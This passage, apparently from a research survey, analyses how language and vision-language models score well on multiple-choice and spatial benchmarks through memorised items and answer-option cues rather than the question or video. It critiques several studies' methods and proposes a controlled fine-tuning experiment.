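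*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens. It found even smaller effects, with a gain of about one point from four repetitions and 19 points from 144. Both studies kept the question alongside the answer choices, so they bear only indirectly on choices-only accuracy. They also used small models, and larger ones memorise more. A model would have little time to forget test items that entered in a final phase of training on selected data, like the one used for InternLM2.

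If Qwen2-72B had memorized some MMLU items and guessed on the rest, it would need to have memorized about 32% of them to score 48.8% without the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for the text of 513 MMLU questions and classed 13.8% of them as contaminated. A model that had memorized all of these and guessed on the rest would score only about 35% without the question. However, a text search misses paraphrases, and the paper's second test, which checks whether models can reconstruct parts of an item, flagged 72.5% of questions on average. These estimates are too far apart to settle whether memorization explains the score. Memorization probably contributes to some of the high scores in the survey, but the evidence shows only that contamination can produce such scores, not that it did. Inference and cues could also produce them.

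### Whether remembering an answer is a bias

In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the question is what the capital of Japan is, and the options are London, Tokyo, Washington and Beijing. If a model chooses Tokyo because it has memorized Tokyo as the answer to this set of options, that is answer-selection bias by the definition used here, because the choice doesn't depend on the question. The model would still choose Tokyo if the question were changed to ask for the capital of China and the options stayed the same.

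Memory of specific test items doesn't help a model on new questions with new options, whereas a general habit, such as preferring C or long answers, would still affect its choices. A model that had learned to pick the longest option would keep its advantage if the correct answers to the new questions also tended to be the longest. Memory and general habits are equally bad for anyone deciding whether to trust a single benchmark score, but they should be counted separately when studying what benchmark-specific training does to a model. Choices-only accuracy on the training items mixes them together.

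Rewording test questions can partly check whether a model has memorized them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average when 100 MMLU questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. The largest drops, 19.8 points, were in law and ethics. The 100 questions covered six subjects, so each subject's figure is based on few questions. Indirect wording may also make a question harder for a model that never saw the original.

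### Detecting and removing contaminated items

Cao and colleagues turned their test into a contamination detector called OPD. It shuffles an item's options four times, shows them to the model without the question, and flags the item if the model picks the right answer at least $T$ times. They tried it on Llama 2 7B after training the model on 5,000 HellaSwag items, with 5,000 MMLU items as the clean set.

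| Threshold | Contaminated items found | Flagged items that were contaminated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=2$ | 84.7% | 76.4% | 0.80 |
| $T=3$ | 76.6% | 83.0% | 0.80 |
| $T=4$ | 58.3% | 92.1% | 0.71 |

*F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, as a fraction.*

The comparison method, from *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024), looks for an order of the options to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Its best F1 was 0.56. This is a weak baseline here because half of the items were contaminated, so flagging every item would have scored 0.67.

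The more serious problem is that all the contaminated items came from one benchmark and all the clean ones from another. Since a classifier trained on HellaSwag's options can get 87% of unseen items right, OPD might have flagged just as many HellaSwag items that Llama 2 had never seen. The test can't show whether OPD detects memory or simply detects HellaSwag. At $T=2$ it also flagged about 26% of the clean items, which is what random guessing would produce:

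$$1-0.75^4-4\times0.25\times0.75^3=0.26.$$

Other detectors can also give a positive result when a model uses cues rather than memory. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) includes one that cuts the question short and checks whether the model still answers correctly. A model that relies on the options could answer correctly even if it had never seen the item.

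Finally, Cao and colleagues ran OPD with all 17 models and removed the items it flagged. So little of C-Eval remained that they left it out. Almost all scores on the other benchmarks fell, by an average of about 16 points on MMLU and 24 on HellaSwag. Qwen2-7B dropped from 78.4% to 33.1% on HellaSwag. The largest models still did well. Qwen2-72B, for example, scored 70.2% on the pruned MMLU.

These drops overstate the effect of contamination and cues, because pruning lowers scores even for a model with neither. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a four-option test. On the other half, it picks the text it finds most plausible and does no better than chance, getting a quarter right, so it scores 62.5% overall. Without the question, it would pick the most plausible text on every item, so OPD would flag the quarter of the test where that text is right. Its guesses on the remaining items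 are all wrong, so its score falls to 50%, a 12.5-point drop caused entirely by removing lucky guesses.

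## Answering without the video after fine-tuning on VSI-Bench questions

A model can learn a benchmark's regularities without seeing any test items, because new questions made by the same procedure share them. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model that answers questions about videos, on 10,000 questions in the style of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

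LLaVA-Video-7B had already been trained to follow instructions about videos before the VSI-Bench fine-tuning, so it was not a base model. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the fine-tuning but not how the model behaved after pretraining alone.

### Regularities in the questions

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions of eight types about 288 videos of real indoor scenes. For seven of the types, a program filled in templates such as "How many chair(s) are in this room?" using object labels and measurements that came with the videos. Of the questions, 2,490 are multiple-choice, such as which object is closest to the stove. The other 2,640 have numerical answers, which are counts, distances, object sizes or room areas.

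Numerical answers can earn partial credit, called mean relative accuracy:

$$\text{MRA}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta\in\{0.5,0.55,\dots,0.95\}}\mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y}<1-\theta\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y$ the right one. If the right count is 3 and the model answers 2, the relative error is one third. That is small enough for four of the ten thresholds, so the answer earns 40% of the credit.

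Yang and colleagues left out objects that appear only once in a room, which helps explain why 2 is the most common count. According to *ReVSI* (2026), which presents a rebuilt version of the benchmark, 2 is the answer to 53% of the counting questions. A model that always answers 2 scores 62%, because it also gets partial credit when the right count is 3.

Object sizes are predictable too. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple predictor built from many decision trees, on features such as the average size of each kind of object. Without any video, it scored 61.4% on object-size questions it had not trained on, while always giving the most frequent answer scored 29.9%.

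The multiple-choice questions also have regularities. In questions about the order in which objects appear, for example, some objects tend to occupy particular places in the right answer. The answer letters probably have no such pattern, because Yang and colleagues spread the right answers over them as evenly as they could.

A numerical question has no options, so a tendency to answer 2 is not, strictly speaking, answer-selection bias. The two biases are closely related, but scores that include numerical questions are only indirect evidence about multiple-choice questions.

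### Nearly equal gains with and without the video

Brown and colleagues wrote the 10,000 training questions with VSI-Bench's templates, but took the rooms from the training splits of the three collections that VSI-Bench draws on. The questions covered every VSI-Bench type except route planning. Fine-tuning on them raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. Each score is an average over both multiple-choice and numerical questions.

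Fine-tuning increased the model's advantage from having the video by only 1.6 points, from 10.8 to 12.4. If the training had mainly taught the model to judge distances and directions from the video, its score without the video should have risen much less, so much of what it learned was evidently available from the questions alone.

Yang and colleagues report that always giving each task's most frequent answer scores 34.0%, about eight points more than the untuned model scored without the video. Learning those answers would therefore account for roughly eight of the 18.8 points in the blind gain, though the two averages may not weight the tasks in the same way. A control model trained on questions with more evenly spread answers would show how much of the gain comes from learning to give a plausible answer when there is no video.

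Some models favour the common answers before any fine-tuning on VSI-Bench questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests without video, LongVILA-8B scored 47.5% on the counting questions because it often answered 2.

The nearly equal gains do not show that the fine-tuned model ignores the video when it has one. Suppose a model gets 57 of 100 questions right with the video, and 45 of those 57 right without it. It could get these scores by answering the 45 from typical values in both cases and using the video only for the other 12. It could also get them by working out all 57 from the video and falling back on typical values only when the video is missing.

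Two models with similar scores without images can differ widely in how much they use the images when given them. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two models on MindCube, a test of reasoning about a scene from a few images. Both models' training had included MindCube's training questions. One scored 51.7% with the images and 50.7% without them, so it made almost no use of them. The other, which Cai and colleagues had trained on a much larger and more varied set of spatial questions, scored 85.6% with the images and 52.5% without.

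A blind score can also miss shortcuts that need the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched a popular set of questions about photographs for simple rules that predict the answer. One rule was to answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found combined words with objects in the image. The 12.4 points that LLaVA-Video-7B gains from the video after fine-tuning could therefore come from such shortcuts as well as from spatial understanding.

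### Counting objects that are not there

*ReVSI* tests more directly whether fine-tuned models use the video. For 997 counting questions, the researchers removed every frame that showed the object being counted and kept the rest of the scene, so the right answer was always 0. They tested several models that other teams had fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, and two of the original models they were fine-tuned from.

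| Model before fine-tuning | Correct | Fine-tuned version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.8% | VST-7B-SFT | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.8% | SpaceR-7B | 8.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 47.7% | VLM3R-7B | 4.1% |

*Numerical questions only.*

*ReVSI* attributes these failures to overfitting and a disregard of the visual input, but the results do not establish that the models disregard the visual input. Most of the fine-tuned models trained on data made by VSI-Bench's procedure, which leaves out counts below 2. A model could learn from such data that 0 is never the answer and still use the video to decide between 2 and 5. That would also be a bias learned from the benchmark's questions, but it would be narrower than ignoring the video.

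LLaVA-Video-7B already had part of this habit before the spatial fine-tuning. It never answered 0 when the researchers gave it an entirely black video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 0 in 99.8% of cases, but its fine-tuned version, VST-7B-SFT, did so in only 0.4%. In this case, the change came with the later training.

The rebuilt benchmark has a more even spread of counts and includes some objects that appear only once. VST-7B-SFT scored 72.0% on the original counting questions, and its starting model scored 36.8%. On the rebuilt questions, they scored 35.4% and 36.9%, so the gain disappeared. But the researchers also corrected many wrong answers in the key, which may account for some of the difference.

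### The stress test

Brown and colleagues also measure how much a model can learn from a benchmark's text alone. They give the model the question and the options and withhold only the image or video. Chandak and colleagues did something similar for text benchmarks by training on the options without the question.

The procedure, which they call the Test-set Stress-Test, has four steps:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts.
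2. Fine-tune a text-only model, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B, on the questions and right answers in four of the parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, and repeat until each part has been the held-out one.
4. Subtract the score that the same model gets without any fine-tuning.

If $s(x)$ is the score on question $x$ from the model that did not train on it, and $s_0(x)$ is the untuned model's score, the result for $N$ questions is

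$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_x\left[s(x)-s_0(x)\right].$$

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. The table covers multiple-choice questions only.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
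| MMStar (control) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

*Average probability of the right option in per cent. Brown and colleagues computed the gains before rounding.*

CV-Bench contains template questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. In its depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42. VideoMME is a general video test, and MMMU contains college-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images.

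MMStar serves as a control because its developers removed questions that language models could answer without the image, then chose the final set by hand. It should therefore contain few large cues, but training added 5.4 points. If something other than large cues, such as learning the format, adds a similar amount on every benchmark, large cues would account for about eight points of the gain on each of VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, and none of the gain on VideoMME or MMMU.

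This is only a rough estimate. MMStar's developers filtered it with prompted models, so, like GoldenSwag, it may still contain cues that a trained model can find. If some of the 5.4 points come from such cues, subtracting all of them removes too much. But some of VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions have only two or three options, so uniform guessing would score about 29%, and the untuned model scored below that. The fine-tuned model beats guessing by about 10 points on VSI-Bench and 4.5 on MMStar, which leaves about six points for larger cues.

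The CV-Bench figure is less stable. The untuned model often began its answer with a word instead of a letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers chance-level credit. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but the extra points would reflect learning the answer format. Repeating the training with other random splits also produced gains ranging from about 13 to 18 points.

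On MMMU, accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the average probability given to the right option fell slightly. This can happen when training makes a model less confident. For example, a model might give the right options of two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 before training, and 0.6 and 0.4 afterwards. The average falls from 0.55 to 0.50, but the model may now choose the right option both times. By either measure, the gain on MMMU is no larger than on the control.

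The score on VSI-Bench's numerical questions rises more, from 24.0% to 46.0%. Always giving the most frequent answer to each of the four numerical tasks would score about 38%, so learning four typical answers could account for about 14 of the 22 points. The other 8 or so points require more specific knowledge, such as the usual size of a particular object. Without a numerical control like MMStar, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning to reply with a sensible number.

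Across all VSI-Bench questions, including numerical ones, the text model gained 17.9 points. The gain was still 17.0 points when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene in the same part of the data, so little of it came from training on other questions about that scene.

These figures replace much larger ones from the first version of the paper. The project page, *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, gave gains of 31.4 points for VSI-Bench and 33.3 for CV-Bench. The before-and-after scores for LLaVA-Video-7B are the same in both versions.

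### Knowledge the model already had

A model can also answer without the image because of what it learned in pretraining. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, even though Brown and colleagues counted its refusals as wrong. They attribute most of this success to knowledge GPT-4o already had, because training on MMMU's text helped Qwen2-7B so little. That comparison alone would be weak, since GPT-4o is a different and much stronger model, but they also tested LLaVA-OneVision with language models of three sizes. Its score without the images or video rose with size on MMMU, by more than adding the images raised it, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

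Most of the ability to answer MMMU questions without the image therefore seems to precede any benchmark-specific training, whereas much of the ability to answer VSI-Bench questions without the video seems to develop only after it.

The distinction is less clear for facts that hold both in the world and in the test. A model may have learned in pretraining that dishwashers are a little under a metre high, and VSI-Bench's answers show the same thing. Yang and colleagues found that untuned models without the video scored higher on object size than always giving the most frequent answer would, probably through common sense. The stress test's subtraction removes only the knowledge that an untuned model uses. If a model learned the usual size of a dishwasher in pretraining but answers poorly without the video before fine-tuning, any later improvement counts as learned from the test.

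*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's answers and added these averages to the prompt. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's score on the numerical distance questions rose from 14% to 61% without training. The model could therefore already use this kind of information but lacked it. Fine-tuning on VSI-Bench's questions can supply the same averages.

A blind test of an untuned model would not reveal this weakness. In *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on images but not on video, and found that VSI-Bench depended much more on visual input than VideoMME did. The stress test showed that a text model could learn far more from VSI-Bench than that result suggested.

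### The pruned benchmark

Brown and colleagues made a smaller version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, by removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They wrote separate filters for each question type, based on the answers' statistics. The filters for object size, for instance, used how close an answer was to the average for that kind of object. The table compares LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions.

| | With video | Without video | Difference |
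|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Pruned, before fine-tuning | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Pruned, after fine-tuning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Gain | 17.4 | 11.7 | 5.7 |

*Scores in per cent, gains in percentage points. All figures include numerical questions.*

On the pruned version, more of the gain depends on the video. Because each overall gain is an average over the kept and removed questions, these figures also imply that fine-tuning added about 23 points on the removed questions with the video and 25 without it. The model's whole improvement on the removed questions could therefore have come from the text alone.

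Random removal had no such effect. When Brown and colleagues deleted a random 54% of the questions in each of ten trials, the fine-tuned model's advantage from the video stayed at an average of 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 16.7 points after the chosen deletions. The filters removed question types unevenly, taking 86% of one kind of direction question and 2% of another, but this does not explain the whole effect. An automated method that removed the same share of every type raised the advantage to 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 for random removal.

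Cambrian-S, which Yang, Huang and colleagues had trained on a large set of spatial questions, gained 6.8 points more from the video on the pruned version than on the original. For the untuned LLaVA-Video-7B and four other general models, the gain from the video changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The two models with large changes also had the highest blind scores on the original benchmark. This fits the idea that training on similar questions had taught them the regularities that the filters removed.

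The pruned version still contains shortcuts. LLaVA-Video-7B's gain from fine-tuning was two thirds as large without the video as with it, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the remaining questions. A higher score on this version is therefore weak evidence of better spatial understanding unless it is reported alongside a score without the video. *SIMS-V* (2025) reports that LLaVA-Video-7B improved by 7.7 points on the pruned version after fine-tuning on 25,000 examples from simulated scenes, and concludes that the model had learned to reason visually. That may be right, but Brown and colleagues' model improved by 11.7 points on the same questions without the video.

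## Whether models use choice cues when they can see the question

Chandak and colleagues found strong cues in the options of several popular benchmarks, but they concede that a model may not use such cues when it also sees the question. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on sentence pairs in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. A few researchers have built similar items for multiple-choice questions.

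### Pairs of questions with the same two options

*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) seems to be the first paper to test directly, on questions with lettered options, whether models use choice cues when they can see the question. It uses pairs of questions that share the same two options but have different right answers. For example, two questions might both offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun right for one and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the question and follows a cue in the options picks the same text both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right and scores 50%, however strong the cue.

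They mined the pairs from 7,611 questions in six commonsense and school science datasets. Their program linked two questions when the right answer to each meant nearly the same as one of the other's wrong options. It then chose the largest set of links in which no question appeared twice, which gave 410 pairs, or 820 questions. Each new wrong option should be plausible, because the question originally came with a near-copy of it. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the questions with versions whose wrong options came from random pairing, and all three found the mined options more plausible.

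Balepur and Rudinger then tested 12 models from the Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi families. They reasoned that a model which owed its high score to the options would drop in the rankings on the new set. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

The rank correlation was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Of the 66 pairs that 12 models make, only four changed order with five examples and three with ten. They conclude that none of the 12 is a "choices-only cheater".

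This is good evidence that no single model rose in the ranking by exploiting the options, but it doesn't rule out that all the models rely on them. Suppose each model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and follows a cue on the rest. If the cue is right 70% of the time on the original questions and 50% on the pairs, the model scores $0.7+0.3k$ on the original test and $0.5+0.5k$ on the pairs. Both scores rise with $k$, so the two rankings are identical even though every model uses the cue when it doesn't know the answer.

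The answers within each pair would say more. Take two models that each know 60% of the answers, one of which follows a cue on the rest while the other guesses at random. Both score 80%, but their errors fall differently:

| On the questions it does not know, the model | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows a cue | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| guesses at random | 64% | 32% | 4% |

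*Share of pairs, if knowing one answer in a pair is independent of knowing the other.*

A model that relies on choice cues will often pick the same text for both questions in a pair and almost never get both wrong. A model that always answers A when stuck would show the same pattern, so each pair would have to appear with its options in both orders to tell the two apart. Balepur and Rudinger report accuracy for single questions, not by pair.

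Their set also leaves out much of the material where cues are strongest. CommonsenseQA and QASC supply 81% of its questions, while PIQA, a test of physical commonsense, supplies four out of 820. The method requires answer texts that recur across questions, which probably favours short ones. It also requires each text to resemble a wrong option somewhere, so an answer that stands out by its length or detail would rarely qualify.

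All 12 were base models and none was fine-tuned for the study, so the result describes how models behave before fine-tuning. Balepur and Rudinger do not say whether any model's pretraining data included the six datasets, although the worked examples in their prompts came from the datasets' training splits.

### What reasoning models write down

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, which might show whether they use the options as a shortcut. In their 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. The results section reports 25 significant gains, rather than 27, with the question shown. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased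 its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

Reasoning seems to help models use the question more than it helps them exploit the options. The clearest example is SuperGPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, as they would if they relied on the options. Reasoning noticeably widened the gap between the two scores.

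To see how models answer correctly without seeing the question, the researchers sorted 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC items by strategy. The models recalled facts, ruled out false options, looked for patterns among the options and guessed the missing question. They also used shallow cues, but on ARC the odds of a right answer were about half as high when the reasoning contained one. On MMLU, no strategy reliably predicted success or failure.

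The models mostly guessed the question correctly when their answer was right, but this doesn't show that the guess led to the answer. A model could pick "trees" for some other reason and then make up a question to fit. Its guess would still be correct more often when "trees" was the right answer.

Guessing a question from its answer options can depend on familiarity with tests. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the question was which resource is renewable or which is a metal. It chose trees on the grounds that the renewability question is more common in education. Training on a benchmark's questions could plausibly improve such guesses, since the model would learn which kinds of questions are common in that benchmark.

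The researchers also examined the reasoning on the same items with the question restored, which is closer to the real test. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and identified patterns. They also still used some shallow cues, but usually to check an answer after solving the problem. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one model wrote that some options were too fast.

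Whether such reasoning is an honest record is hard to establish. It passed three checks:

- Models mostly kept the answer they had given without reasoning.
- GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked over 90% of the time.
- When the researchers altered 42 items, for instance by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

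The first two checks show that the reasoning is consistent with the answer, which could be true even if the reasoning omits the real cause. The third check is better, but it relies on an obvious oddity, a banana listed among scientific purposes. A slight preference for longer options might never appear in the text. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

Editing an answer choice tests the model's stated reason more directly. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and wrote that the engine was the only item not found in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also correctly answers the hidden question about heat-releasing reactions. The model then picked the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was the wrong answer. This confirms the stated reason in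 one case, but the model still couldn't see the question.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) always showed models the question, but varied whether they saw the options and whether they could reason before or after seeing them. Large models did significantly better when they reasoned after seeing the options than when they had to write their own answer, which Raman and colleagues attribute to information in the options. So the options help even when models can see the question, but some of that help may be legitimate. For example, a model might find the right answer by trying each option in an equation, which is different from choosing the longest option.

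### Easy items produce the same pattern

Another way to look for reliance on choice cues is to check whether, when shown the question, models do better on items that can also be answered without it. *BenchMarker* has the data for this. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks without the question, and about 49% of the items counted as solvable by majority vote. The share was 88% on PIQA, 84% on HellaSwag and 83% on TruthfulQA, but only 14% on CommonsenseQA and 13% on QASC, the two main sources of Balepur and Rudinger's pairs.

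Ten models then answered the full items, averaging 84.5% on those solvable without the question and 69.0% on the others. Models that never used a cue could also produce this difference, so it does not establish that cues helped.

Suppose that half the items are easy and half are hard. With the question, models get 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones right. Without it, they get 70% and 30% right, because on easy items they can more often see that an option is false. The items solved without the question are then 70% easy, and the others are 30% easy. Accuracy with the question is

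$$0.7\times95\%+0.3\times60\%=84.5\%$$

on the first group and

$$0.3\times95\%+0.7\times60\%=70.5\%$$

on the second. This is almost the measured difference, and it comes entirely from difficulty.

*BenchMarker* tries to separate shortcuts from sensible inference by counting an item as having a shortcut only if the models answer it correctly without the question and also fail to guess what the question was. The second condition lowers the share of items counted from 49% to about 12%, and on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. When the models could see the question, they were no more accurate on items with shortcuts than on the rest (77% for both groups, averaged over items).

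The TruthfulQA figure is probably too low. Its options often restate the question, so a model can easily guess the question from them and still choose the odd one out. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on choice cues. The items left after removing those with easily guessed questions may be harder than average. If cues raised accuracy on them from 70% to 77%, for example, it could match the average for all items.

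### Fine-tuning on COPA with and without cues

The best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to use choice cues while the question is visible comes from COPA, a test of choosing the more likely of two causes or effects. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) found that some common words appear more often in COPA's right alternatives than in its wrong ones, or the reverse. For example, when the word "a" appears in only one of the two alternatives, that alternative is right 57.5% of the time. A RoBERTa model trained on the alternatives alone scored 59.6%, against 50% for guessing.

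The researchers then mirrored all 500 training items by keeping both alternatives and writing a new premise that made the wrong one right. For example, the premise "The woman hummed to herself" is followed by the alternatives that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous, and the new premise "The woman trembled" makes the second one right. Every alternative in the combined set is right once and wrong once, so its wording alone doesn't predict whether it is right.

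They fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on the original or the balanced items and tested them on ordinary COPA items with the premise included. They split the 500 test items into the 190 that the model trained on alternatives alone had solved in all three runs and the remaining 310. Kavumba and colleagues later used the same split for RoBERTa-large after much shorter training.

| Model and training items | With option cues | Without | Gap |
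|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 8 original | 79.1 | 77.4 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa, 16 original | 77.0 | 77.4 | −0.4 |
| RoBERTa, 32 original | 77.7 | 76.8 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, 64 original | 80.2 | 78.1 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa, 100 original | 84.6 | 80.0 | 4.6 |
| RoBERTa, 500 original | 91.6 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa, 500 balanced | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 balanced | 88.9 | 89.0 | −0.1 |
| BERT, 500 original | 83.9 | 71.9 | 12.0 |
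| BERT, 500 balanced | 76.8 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| BERT, 1,000 balanced | 74.7 | 74.4 | 0.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs; gaps in percentage points.*

The balanced rows are a control that most other studies lack. If the items with cues were simply easier, BERT should also do better on them after balanced training, but with 1,000 balanced items it hardly does. After training on the same number of original items, the gap between items with and without cues is 8 points wider for BERT and about 4 points wider for RoBERTa than after balanced training. BERT evidently learned to use the cues even though it could read the premise.

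RoBERTa's gap was close to zero with up to 32 training items and grew after that. This suggests that it did not start out relying on these cues, although neither study tested it with no training items. The evidence for RoBERTa is also weaker, because the gaps are small for a test of 500 items and the two studies trained it differently. Kavumba and colleagues had the model fill in a prompt, while the 2019 study added an output layer.

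The effect probably depends on the data. Elazar and colleagues applied their swap test to models fine-tuned on ten datasets, including sentence pairs, reading comprehension and questions about images. Some models ignored part of the input, but this varied mainly with the dataset. Models trained on datasets that contained cues did not always rely on them. Adding swapped examples to the training data often made models less likely to ignore part of the input.

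### A test before and after training

COPA has no lettered options, and both models scored each alternative separately. No published study seems to have given paired questions with lettered options to one model before and after benchmark-specific training. In one of the closest attempts, Balepur and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B in two ways and measured its accuracy with and without the question, but did not use paired questions.

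*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions and warns that models can eliminate weak options instead of reasoning. It finds that models learn patterns tied to the number of options in the training questions. The models can see the questions when they learn these patterns, but the patterns concern the number of options rather than their wording.

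*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested models without task-specific training on pairs of Winograd sentences, in which a small change of wording changes what a pronoun refers to. Under strict scoring of the pairs, popular pretrained models did no better than chance. A base checkpoint that performs this badly may be unable to do the task, so its errors would be weak evidence of whether it uses cues.

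A suitable experiment would start with a base checkpoint that can already map its answer to the right letter. Researchers would mirror a lettered benchmark as the 2019 study mirrored COPA, keeping the options and writing new questions. They would fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on the original training items and another on mirrored ones, then test the base checkpoint and both copies on held-out pairs with the options in both orders. An options-only classifier could identify which option text the cues favour in each pair.

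Comparing how often a model picks the favoured text for both questions with how often it picks the other text for both shows whether it follows the cues. Suppose the base checkpoint does the first on 60 pairs and the second on 50. If the copy trained on the original items moved to 70 and 10, while the control stayed about even, the benchmark's cues would have created the bias, even if accuracy had also risen. If the counts instead fell to 25 and 20, the training would have taught the model more answers without making it follow the cues.

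If the base checkpoint already scored 100 and 10, that would suggest the bias came from pretraining. If both fine-tuned copies became equally lopsided, something else would be the cause. For instance, the questions paired with the favoured texts might be easier, or learning the format might have exposed a preference the base checkpoint already had.
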